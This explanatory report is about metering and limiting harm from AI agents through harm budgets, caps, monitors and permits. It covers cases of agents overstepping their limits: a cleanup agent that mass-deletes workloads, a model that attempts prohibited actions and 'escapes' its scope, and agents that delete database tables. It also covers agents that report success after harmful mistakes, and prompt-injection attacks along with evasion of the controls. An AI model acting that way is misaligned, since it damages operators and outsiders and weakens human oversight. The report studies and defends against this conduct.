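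AI incidents may be becoming rarer relative to use while the largest losses grow. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5 times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of incident. Over a similar period, the largest losses grew. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, claiming they had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

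Insurers normally manage unpredictable losses by pooling many policies. Trout and colleagues argue that pooling fails when one loss can exceed all the others combined, because each new policy then adds catastrophic risk faster than it adds premiums. A harm budget has the same weakness. The operator's best remedy is to limit what any single agent can destroy or spend. If no event in the table could cost more than $10,000, the fleet would still have 3,875 events a year, but they would cost $2.2 million instead of $19.7 million. The number of events would then be a better measure of the damage.

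### A worked estimate

OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, in which a monitor gave 34 severe flags to GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 tasks, provide enough data to try out a forecast. The rate is 34 ÷ 54,218, or 0.0627%. For 100,000 similar tasks, the expected number of flags is

100,000 × 34 ÷ 54,218 ≈ 63

The actual number of flags could differ from the expected 63 because the measured rate may be wrong and because the count varies by chance from one batch of tasks to the next. A gamma-Poisson model accounts for both. The gamma distribution describes the possible rates. With a prior that adds no information, it has a shape of 34, a mean of 0.0627%, and a standard deviation of 1/√34 of the mean, which is about 17%, or 10.8 flags. The Poisson distribution describes the chance variation at any given rate, with a standard deviation of √63, or about 7.9 flags. The combined standard deviation is √(10.8² +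 7.9²), or about 13.4 flags.

The 80th percentile of the combined distribution is 74 flags. An operator with a limit of 74 would therefore have roughly a one in five chance of exceeding it even if its agents were no worse than in the test. The eagle model takes its percentile from the uncertainty in the rate alone, which would give about 72 here.

The monitor also misses some severe actions. If it detected half of them, the expected true number would be 63 ÷ 0.5, or about 125, with an 80th percentile of 145. The expected number would be 70 if it detected 90%, and 209 if it detected 30%. Nobody has published the true detection probability, and the forecast depends on it more than on anything in the gamma-Poisson model. Accounting for false alarms would lower the estimate. OpenAI says that every top-severity flag its monitor has raised outside artificial tests was a mistake, so some flags at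 the level below may be wrong too.

So far the calculation assumes that flags are independent. The next table keeps the average at 63 and changes only how they cluster:

| Assumption | 80th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flags | 74 | 86 |
| Flags arrive in batches of ten | 80 | 110 |
| One period in ten has a shared fault that multiplies the rate by five | About 57 | About 220 |

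In the last row, the 80th percentile falls although the bad periods are far worse. Nine periods in ten are quieter than average, with about 45 flags each, and the remaining one has about 224. A regulator that set the limit at the 80th percentile would choose a lower number that took no account of the periods that should worry it most. The table also overstates the strength of the evidence. If the original 34 flags had come in batches of ten, they would amount to only three or four independent observations, and the rate would be much less certain.

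A larger fleet does not solve this. Xu and colleagues show that when a common fault can strike everyone at once, the variation in the average loss per task approaches a fixed amount however many tasks there are:

variance → q(1 − q) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

Here q is the chance of the fault. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the standard deviation never falls below about 86% of the mean. Trout and colleagues consider shared faults likely because three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Human employees also make mistakes, but they don't all change overnight the way agents can after a software update.

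These figures illustrate a method and are not a proposed limit. They count a monitor's flags in a simulation, where nobody lost anything. OpenAI treats the results more as a signal about its internal use than as a measure of safety elsewhere. When another model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

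### From a tolerated probability to a number of steps

Forbidden harms need a different calculation, because the regulator wants to know the chance that even one occurs. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats a task as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, cause an effect outside its permitted scope (an "escape") or carry on. The first three outcomes end the task, and the chance of each, given that the agent is still working, is called its hazard.

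If e is the hazard of an escape and h is the total hazard of all the endings, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e ÷ h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Bouke turns this round to find the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance within a tolerance, ε:

maximum K = ln(1 − εh ÷ e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has an 8% chance of finishing, a 1.9% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of escaping, so h is 10%. Even with unlimited attempts, only 1% of tasks end in an escape, because the agent usually finishes first. If the tolerance is 0.5%, the formula gives 6.58, so the agent may make six attempts. If the tolerance is 1% or more, it needs no limit.

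If the task is impossible, h falls to 2% and the eventual chance of an escape rises from 1% to 5%. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by training agents to give up readily, and also by making escapes harder. In one experiment that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs, but they took effect in only 41%.

The formula assumes that the hazards stay constant, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps failing. If the chance of an escape doubled to 0.2% after the third attempt, six attempts would carry a risk of about 0.67%, and the limit would drop from six to four. An agent that knows it is running out of attempts may also behave differently, so hazards measured under one limit may not apply under another. For varying hazards, Bouke replaces the formula with a sum over the attempts, but this requires data on each attempt. None of the 102 evaluations he examined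 reported all the data the full model requires.

A tolerance set for one task is also much too loose for a fleet. If agents made six attempts at each of 1,000 independent tasks of the kind above, the chance of at least one escape would be about 99%. To keep the chance for the whole fleet below 0.5%, the risk per task would have to stay below about one in 200,000, and the risk from these agents' first attempt alone is higher than that.

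### How much harm is acceptable?

To judge whether a forecast of 63 flags is too high, a regulator needs a limit set independently of the forecast. For marine mammal deaths, regulators use potential biological removal, a limit calculated with a formula based on how fast a population can replace its losses. No such formula exists for agent harm, so a regulator would have to choose a standard.

Human performance is the obvious benchmark, and comparing harms per task, such as lost files, is fair if agents replace human workers. Suppose a careful assistant handles 500 tasks a month and causes one harm in every 10,000, the same rate as the million-task fleet in the earlier example. She causes one harm every 20 months, and the fleet causes 100 a month. If the fleet replaces 2,000 such assistants, total harm stays the same. If it mostly does work that nobody would otherwise have done, most of that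 harm is extra.

Meeting the human standard also does little to satisfy someone harmed by a mistake that a human would probably have avoided. Beckers and colleagues describe an automated system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The hospital defends the system by citing its better average, while the patient's family objects to the missed tumour. The same dispute would arise with any agent that makes fewer mistakes than people but different ones.

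Another standard is the consent of the people at risk. A company can accept that its agents will sometimes lose its own files, and set a limit on those losses in a contract, but the strangers who receive its agents' emails have not agreed to any risk. Surveys could ask what the public would tolerate, but the answers might depend on how familiar the risk is. *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers and colleagues, suggests that people ignore a one in a million risk of death when they drive to buy headache tablets but take it seriously when it comes from a poisonous gas. Agents are new, so early surveys may produce strict limits that later loosen only because people have got used to the risk.

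Under Xu and colleagues' economic test, automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. The test shows whether a deployment is worthwhile for those who pay for it, but it protects outsiders only to the extent that they can successfully claim for their losses. Someone who never discovers that an agent leaked her address, for example, will not make a claim.

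The closest analogue to potential biological removal would be a limit based on capacity to recover. Suppose a company's IT staff can restore at least 200 lost files a month. The company might reserve half of that capacity for ordinary accidents and apply a safety factor of 0.5 to the rest to allow for errors in the estimate, which would leave 50 files a month for the agents. It could test its estimate with recovery drills. The limit would rise with better backups and fall with staff cuts, which would give the company a reason to invest in repair.

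This standard doesn't account for the fact that people who can repair damage may not be willing to spend their time on it. It also works only where repair is possible. The recovery rate for privacy is close to zero, so the limit is also close to zero. A larger privacy budget would need some other justification, such as the consent of the people whose information is at risk.

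## Can software meter and enforce a harm budget while agents run?

A cleanup agent at Anthropic deleted about 200 workloads, meaning programs running on a shared computer cluster, in 90 seconds. Sachin Malhotra, who works on the company's software-testing systems, describes the incident in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). The agent was removing workloads it had identified as unneeded. One stage of its command returned nothing, so the filter that should have selected a few workloads disappeared and the command matched all of them. The deletions affected the work of about 20 engineers. Some of the workloads were long training runs, and some of those may have had no checkpoint, a saved copy from which a run can resume.

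The access rules did not stop the agent, because it was using Malhotra's credentials and he had permission to delete everything it deleted. A neighbouring team then built a check that caps hourly deletions for each kind of resource in each namespace (a section of the cluster). Engineers can override the cap in exceptional cases. According to AI Engineer's *Sachin Malhotra*, a profile by the organisers of the conference where he spoke, the override does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

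Software can count an agent's deletions exactly and refuse any that exceed a cap. The cap works even when the agent chooses badly, whereas cost limits in training work by influencing its choices. However, deleting an abandoned test uses as much of the allowance as deleting a month-long training run, so the cap limits exposure to harm but not how much harm each deletion does.

### Caps that refill

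Malhotra recommends a cap on every kind of write, with an allowance that refills over time so that nobody has to approve routine work. The cleanup agent was deleting about 2.2 workloads per second. A cap of 20 an hour, for example, would have stopped it after about nine seconds.

A refilling cap limits the rate of harm but not the total. At twenty deletions an hour, an agent that consistently misjudged which workloads were unused could delete 200 that were in use within ten hours, without exceeding the cap. Hawaii's turtle caps also refill, but only once a year. An operator could keep the hourly cap and add a weekly limit of, say, 50 deletions.

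Separate allowances can also add up to a large total. If the 200 workloads had been spread over 20 namespaces, with ten in each, a cap of 20 per namespace would not have stopped any deletions. Malhotra suggests smaller allowances for shared namespaces, but in this case only a limit on the total would have helped.

For totals, Malhotra relies on alarms he calls tripwires. In wildlife terms, these are review triggers, while the refilling cap is a hard cap. One of his team's agents opened an investigation whenever a test job failed. One morning it opened far more investigations per hour than normal, and the alarm alerted the engineer on call. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of jobs had failed because of the same infrastructure fault. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations, and it did so the next time. Malhotra reports that a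 written instruction like this one works about 80% of the time, so he does not rely on instructions to enforce limits.

He uses an "undo test" to decide how much freedom an agent should have. If the agent could restore the previous state by itself and the possible damage from a mistake is acceptable, it may go ahead and the system logs what it did. Otherwise, somebody else has to approve the action. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on and off for staff who are trying it out, but a person must approve its release to customers.

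Malhotra also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. His team's agent is allowed to turn a disabled software test back on, because if that is a mistake, the test fails and everyone can see it. The agent is not allowed to disable a test, because a bug could then reach users while every check still passes. Unnoticed mistakes also weaken a harm budget, because harm that nobody notices is never deducted from it.

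All these controls need a reliable record of which agent did what. At Anthropic, every request from an agent passes through a separate program that labels it with the agent's identity, and any job the agent starts inherits the label. If jobs didn't inherit the label, an agent that split its work into ten jobs could accidentally receive ten allowances. Malhotra's evidence comes from a few incidents at one company, so it shows that such controls are practical but not how much harm they prevent.

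### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services have worked with a similar limit since at least 2015. They set a reliability target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) allows a service that receives a million requests in four weeks to fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all new releases except urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review, even if the total is still within the limit.

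Google allows its services some errors partly because of cost. *Embracing Risk* says that the next step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last, and that users often can't tell the difference because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. Google wants its services to beat their reliability targets, but not by much. A wildlife agency would not accept this approach to the killing or harming of protected animals.

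Two features of error budgets would suit agents. First, in the version published by USENIX (2015), a computing association, an independent monitoring system measures failures, so the team that wants to release new software does not count its own errors. Second, the sanction is mild, since the service keeps running and only changes to it stop, because changes cause roughly 70% of outages in Thurgood's example. An operator whose agents exceeded their budget could likewise freeze model updates and new permissions while the existing agents kept working. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes a budget for agents' autonomy that would include their use of the error budget, but has not tested it.

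Error budgets work because most of the failures they count do little harm. A user whose page fails to load can try again. Google distinguishes this from a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another, which would justify taking the whole service down.

### Why stopping after a loss is too late

An error budget responds to failures that have already happened, so even a short delay matters when an agent acts quickly and irreversibly. Suppose an alarm had been set to stop Anthropic's cleanup agent after 20 deletions but took a minute to react. The agent would have deleted 20 workloads after nine seconds and about 153 by the time it was stopped at 69 seconds.

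Mohammadi tested this kind of control in the simulation of 50 purchasing agents. A circuit breaker stopped all purchases once the observed loss reached the company's tolerance. When losses were visible instantly, the final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance, because the purchase that pushed the loss past the tolerance had already gone through. When losses became visible only after 50 time steps, as long as the rush of buying lasted, the final loss was 2.2 times the tolerance. With no shared control, it was 2.4 times.

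Hawaii's swordfish fishery can stop when the observed turtle count reaches the cap because its boats catch turtles one at a time and report them from sea. Agents can do their damage before the first report arrives, and some losses take much longer to discover. For irreversible actions, the software has to deduct the expected harm from the budget before the agent acts.

### The irreversibility budget

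Mohammadi proposes charging each action for its residual loss, the part of the loss that remains after refunds, repairs and cancellations. In the simulation, for each purchase,

residual loss = price × (1 − share recovered)

The company recovers 75% of the price on average, but the share varies. To be cautious, the system deducts the 95th percentile of the residual loss, 52% of the price, from the budget. A $15,000 purchase therefore loses $3,750 on average but uses $7,800 of the budget.

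The system keeps separate budgets for the agent, its workflow, and the tenant, which is the company or customer that owns the whole fleet. Before a purchase goes through, a pricing service that the agent does not control sets the charge. If the charge fits in all three budgets, the software reserves it in all three at once, so that two agents cannot both claim the last of the money. Otherwise, the software refuses the purchase. The reservation becomes permanent when the purchase is complete, but if the agent cancels, the reserved amount returns to the budgets. The software charges actions it does not recognise at the highest rate that could apply.

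Suppose a price alert prompts all 50 agents to spend their full $50,000 at once. Each purchase is within the agent's own cap, but together they cost $2.5 million. On average, the company would lose $625,000 of that, two and a half times its tolerance of $250,000. If the agents share a budget of $250,000, the software charges each purchase $26,000 against it. Nine purchases bring the total charge to $234,000, and the software refuses the tenth because it would raise the total to $260,000. On average, the company loses a total of $112,500 on the nine purchases.

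The simulated purchases were mostly smaller, with a median of about $15,000. With individual caps alone, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, and the average loss was 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. With the shared budget, the average loss stayed near 0.48 of the tolerance whatever the size of the fleet, because a full budget contains $3,750 of average loss for every $7,800 charged, and 3,750 ÷ 7,800 is 0.48. No run with the shared budget exceeded the tolerance, although 300 runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.3%.

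Reserving and confirming a charge against the budget took 2.6 millionths of a second on a single machine. A real system would be slower because it would have to save every charge permanently and coordinate between machines.

Charging each action a percentile of its possible loss works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an agent's deletions each have a 1% chance of destroying a $100,000 file and otherwise do no harm. The 95th percentile of the loss is zero, so the agent could make 100 deletions without using any budget, with a 63% chance of destroying at least one such file. Mohammadi acknowledges that such charges do not add up properly across actions and mentions the average loss in the worst cases as an alternative. For these deletions, the average over the worst 5% of cases is $20,000, so a budget of $250,000 would allow only 12.

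### What the shared budget costs, and how it fails

A shared budget also blocks worthwhile purchases. In the simulation, it allowed all the ordinary purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of those the alert prompted. Once the budget was used up, the agents could not make even routine purchases until it refilled. The tenth agent in the example above is like a fishing crew that has caught no turtles when the fleet reaches its cap.

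In Mohammadi's tests, limiting one runaway workflow to 60% of the budget raised the share of work a neighbouring workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Letting an outside authority approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of the purchases after the rush, but added $75,000 of exposure. The system records these exceptions separately instead of raising the budget, so anyone reviewing the accounts can see that the company chose to accept more risk.

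Doubling the budget also allows more purchases, but it weakens the protection, as do errors in the charges:

| Setting | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Budget equal to the tolerance, correct charges | 0% |
| Budget twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Charges half as high as they should be | 32% |
| A shared cause cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the system corrects the charges after five time steps | 39% |

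In the fourth row, the most worrying case, the company recovers only 25% of the price. A $15,000 purchase then loses $11,250 on average, but the system still charges $7,800 for it. If such purchases used up the whole $250,000 budget, the company would lose about $360,000. Correcting the charges helps only if it happens almost at once. In a rush of buying that lasted 50 time steps, correcting them after ten steps was no better than not correcting them at all.

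When charges were four times the correct level, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed purchases, by value. An operator would notice this quickly, whereas charges that are too low let losses grow while the accounts look healthy. Mohammadi therefore recommends erring on the high side.

Records of real agents suggest that their actions often have shared causes. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one, whether an agent took an action such as a refund or a cancellation depended much more on the task than on the individual run. In the other, researchers had planted instructions for agents with different tasks to find. On average, 84% of the runs with the same instruction took the same outside action. Charges that treat runs as independent would underestimate the total in both cases.

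The software can therefore ensure that charges never exceed the limit, but whether losses also stay within it depends on the prices. The simulation's prices were correct by construction, except where Mohammadi deliberately changed them. A real operator would have to estimate them from harm rates that are still poorly known.

### Pricing an action against a safe alternative

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, takes a similar approach from the field of insurance. The system compares each action with a safe default fixed in advance. For sending an email, the default might be saving a draft, and for deleting a table from a database, it is recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the charge as

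charge = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

The charge can't be negative, so an agent earns no credit for actions that reduce risk. The reference formula for risk gives extra weight to large losses:

risk = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

γ sets the level of caution in the formula. Suppose γ is 1/20,000 and the safe default carries no risk. An action with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 then has a charge of about $129, slightly more than its average loss of $100. If the possible loss is $100,000, the average loss is $1,000 but the charge is about $18,100. The charge grows 140-fold when the possible loss grows tenfold, so this formula avoids the problem that a percentile has with rare disasters.

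When an agent proposes an action, the system cautiously estimates how much of the harm budget it would use. If enough budget remains, the system reserves that amount and issues a one-time permission. Before the action goes ahead, the system checks that the relevant data have not changed since the estimate. If too little budget remains, the system takes the safe default or asks a person. Reading data, adding new records and making small payments use none of the budget.

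Chen proves that total losses will stay within the total reserve with a chosen probability, provided that the individual estimates are sound. The estimates have to be very conservative, because 95% confidence over 100 actions in effect requires 99.95% confidence for each action.

One test simulated five customer-service cases, such as a suspicious refund request. Wrongly refusing honest customers counted as a loss, so a system that blocked everything would still have had losses.

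| Control | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| No control | 100% | $302 |

Authority here means the proposed actions, weighted by how consequential they are. With a budget of 700, the system released slightly more authority than the fixed cap did, with about half the loss. The result is promising, but it comes from only five invented cases.

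In the database tests, the system no longer reliably prevented destructive actions once the budget was large enough to cover them. In a live test, three language models worked on two tasks in which a mistaken deletion would be costly. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500, just enough to cover deleting a whole table, two models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third in two of five. Replays of 360 recorded runs showed the same sudden change. At a budget of 6,250, no run destroyed anything and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of runs took the destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, about as much as with no control.

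A budget large enough to cover a ruinous action allows that action, so operators would still have to forbid some actions outright. They would also need different budgets for different kinds of work. The system needed a budget of 289 to release half of the agent's authority in the customer-service simulation, 1,014 for recorded airline bookings and 6,457 for the database. With a budget of 500, the models proposed an average of between 1.0 and 2.4 further chargeable actions after a refusal.

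### Thresholds that rise

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts activity, which is easier to measure than loss. It combines limits taken from the user's request with thresholds based on past runs of similar tasks. If the user says to send at most three emails, the system blocks the fourth. If the user sets no limit, the system compares the agent's total actions, total writes and amount of text processed with the 95th percentile for past runs. About one ordinary run in 20 will exceed each threshold.

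When an agent's next action would cross a threshold, the system holds the action, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous level. The agent may then continue. A threshold of eight writes becomes 12 after one intervention, 18 after two and 27 after three. This resembles a review trigger, except that the agent conducts the review and the next trigger is always higher. Raising the threshold limits how often the system interrupts an agent with an unusually long but legitimate task, but it does not cap the total.

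Most of the tests measured protection against prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% |
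| ASB | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% |

Most of the benefit came from controls other than the rising thresholds. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request alone cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding a list of permitted tools cut them to 5.9%. Adding the thresholds cut them to 1.4%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the part of DTap where Du and colleagues made the same comparison, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks. The past runs also came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so they were probably a better guide than most operators would have.

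Another test is closer to incidental harm because it involved no attacker. When a web address returned a "not found" error, unprotected agents often searched places the user had not authorised. They did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, compared with none with RATION and 25.0% with the best of the other defences tested. When a site refused requests because it had received too many, RATION reduced the unsafe share from 11.1% to zero. Judging by the percentages, the samples were probably small, perhaps a dozen runs in the "not found" case, but the difference in that case is large.

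Counting activity can also miss harm completely, which makes activity a poor surrogate for harm, as acres of forest were for spotted owls. An agent can delete 200 workloads with a single command, which RATION's standard thresholds would treat as one write. The cap at Anthropic counts the deletions themselves, however few commands the agent uses.

Du and colleagues, Mohammadi and Chen all found that deliberate evasion could defeat weaker versions of their systems, so a budget designed for accidents needs separate protection against attackers.

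### What recovery can restore

Residual loss depends on how much the operator can recover, and agents may do part of that work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could clean up after harm. Its benchmark, BackBench, has 50 tasks based on about 25 starting situations, such as lost files, exposed data and malicious programs. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel instead of a private one. A good recovery is to delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right place and tell the people concerned.

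Li and colleagues first asked people to compare written recovery plans, collecting 1,130 comparisons. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained a small model on these judgements and used it to choose the best of ten plans. They estimate that human judges would prefer the resulting recovery to that of the same agent without the model's help 67% of the time. This shows that agents can learn to recover in ways people like better, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage they repaired.

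The benchmark also starts after somebody has discovered the harm, which is a generous assumption because agents often report success after a harmful mistake. Li and colleagues accept that some damage is irreversible or beyond an agent's resources. They also warn that the prospect of recovery could weaken the incentive to prevent harm.

An operator can make recovery more likely before anything goes wrong. If a training run saves a checkpoint every hour, deleting the run destroys at most an hour of computing, so it can use much less of the harm budget than deleting a run with no checkpoint. This gives engineers who want more freedom for their agents a reason to save their work.

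A refund must account for the recovery that the charge already assumed. Suppose an agent has used $7,800 of budget on a $15,000 purchase and the company later recovers 80% of the price. The company has lost $3,000, so $4,800 can go back into the budget. Refunding the full $12,000 that the supplier returned would give the agent more budget than it had spent. Mohammadi would use records of completed transactions to establish how much the company recovered. The simulation left refunds out, which probably makes the shared budget look more restrictive than it would be. Chen does not return unused reserve immediately, but keeps the data to improve later prices.

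## Who could issue permits for agent harm, and what would follow a breach?

Software can block an action that exceeds a harm budget, but someone has to set the budget, check the count and decide what happens to an operator that goes over. Congress gave federal agencies that job for incidental harm to whales and eagles. No agency has it for AI agents, and the parties that might take it on differ a good deal in what they can see and stop.

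### Four possible issuers

The simplest issuer is the operator. Anthropic's cap on hourly deletions is an example of a limit set by an operator. An operator holds its agents' logs and can stop the agents within seconds, but it profits from a generous limit and a low count of harms. Its logs also show little of what happens to outsiders. They may record that an agent emailed the wrong person, but not that the recipient passed the email to a competitor.

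Many operators rent their models from another company, the vendor, so the evidence is split among more parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's server. The server's owner sees a flood of requests but can't tell whose agent is sending them. The vendor could suspend the account responsible, but it sees only each account and the text going in and out of its model, not the flood, so it doesn't know which account to suspend.

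Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive string in something the agent will read, for example a made-up reference code in a support message. The vendor then searches a short period of its logs for that string. In their tests, this nearly always found the right session if the operator wasn't trying to hide. The method can't trace an agent that has already finished reading, and it doesn't work for models that operators run on their own computers.

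An insurer could make a harm limit a condition of cover and charge careless operators more. It can demand an audit before it sells a policy, but after that it learns about harms mostly from claims, and many agent harms are too small to be worth claiming for. It also has little reason to care about losses above the policy's maximum. Cancelling a policy stops the agents only if the law makes cover compulsory.

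A sector regulator, such as a banking or health authority, already knows what harm looks like in its field and can usually demand records or suspend a licence. However, an agent that pays invoices, books hospital appointments and emails clients might fall under several regulators, or under none if its operator isn't in a licensed industry.

A general AI regulator could add up the harm from one model across every industry, which no sector regulator can do. But it would need reports from a great many operators, and it would know less about each field than that field's own regulator.

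| Issuer | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its agents' actions, but little of the effect on outsiders | Any of its agents, at once |
| Insurer | Claims, and whatever its audits cover | Its own cover, and so the agents where cover is compulsory |
| Sector regulator | Harm in its own industry, if companies must report it | Use of agents by the companies it licenses |
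| General AI regulator | Harm from one model across industries, if operators must report it | A model or an operator everywhere, if the law grants that power |

The last two rows depend on laws that mostly don't exist yet for office agents but do exist for driverless cars, which also occasionally hurt people while operating lawfully.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) explains that a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles at each stage of testing, and heavy trucks 500,000. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument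 with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

Test miles alone are weak evidence that a car is safe. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research suggesting that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety from deaths and injuries. Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the benchmark the robotaxi company Waymo uses for the city streets where it operates. A car four times as dangerous would average 0.75 injury crashes over a 50,000-mile stage, so it would have a 47% chance of completing the stage without one. A trial period for office agents would have the same weakness, because an agent that causes harm in one task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without causing any.

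California's permit for deploying autonomous vehicles sets no limit on crashes. The DMV must find that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, but Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define that phrase. The permit does limit where and how fast the cars can drive. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply again before it adds a new area or type of road, or raises its cars' top speed by more than 15 mph. An agent's permit could likewise require a new application before the operator lets the agent make payments.

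Driverless car companies must report crashes and miles driven, so the California DMV can calculate a crash rate. Operators of AI agents have no general duty to report how many tasks their agents perform. The DMV also gets information from outside the company. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. A hospital with an overloaded booking system might want the same power over agents.

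### The freeway restriction on Waymo

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Earlier that month, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get past Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the cars an imminent hazard because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo had already stopped using freeways once, in May, and then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

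Nobody was hurt in the incidents on Highway 101, and Waymo says there were no collisions (reported in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The incidents would not have used any of a budget that counted only injuries. The DMV acted on repeated near misses of one kind, and it banned Waymo from freeways, where they had happened, but not from city streets.

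Waymo's record on those streets is good. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
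| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's advantage ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

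These figures don't contradict the DMV's order, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' related concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A good average in one setting doesn't justify an allowance in another, so an operator whose agents are careful with email shouldn't get a generous budget for deleting databases.

The order took effect at once and stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. A company can demand a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction applies in the meantime. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit at once on several other grounds, such as misrepresented safety information. On the remaining grounds, such as a failure to answer its requests for information, it must give 30 days' notice.

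In October 2023 a car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, in part because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise has since lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. The threat to punish concealment more severely than the harm itself is worth copying, since every count in a harm budget depends on honest reports.

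### Risk criteria in Europe and at the UN

The European Union's 2022 rules on automated driving, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, derived from accident data for existing vehicles. The criterion guides the decision to let a vehicle onto the market, but it isn't an allowance that a manufacturer may use up.

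To show with 95% confidence that its cars meet the criterion, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. Regulators therefore have to rely on other evidence. The first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, rests on a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the audited system and monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

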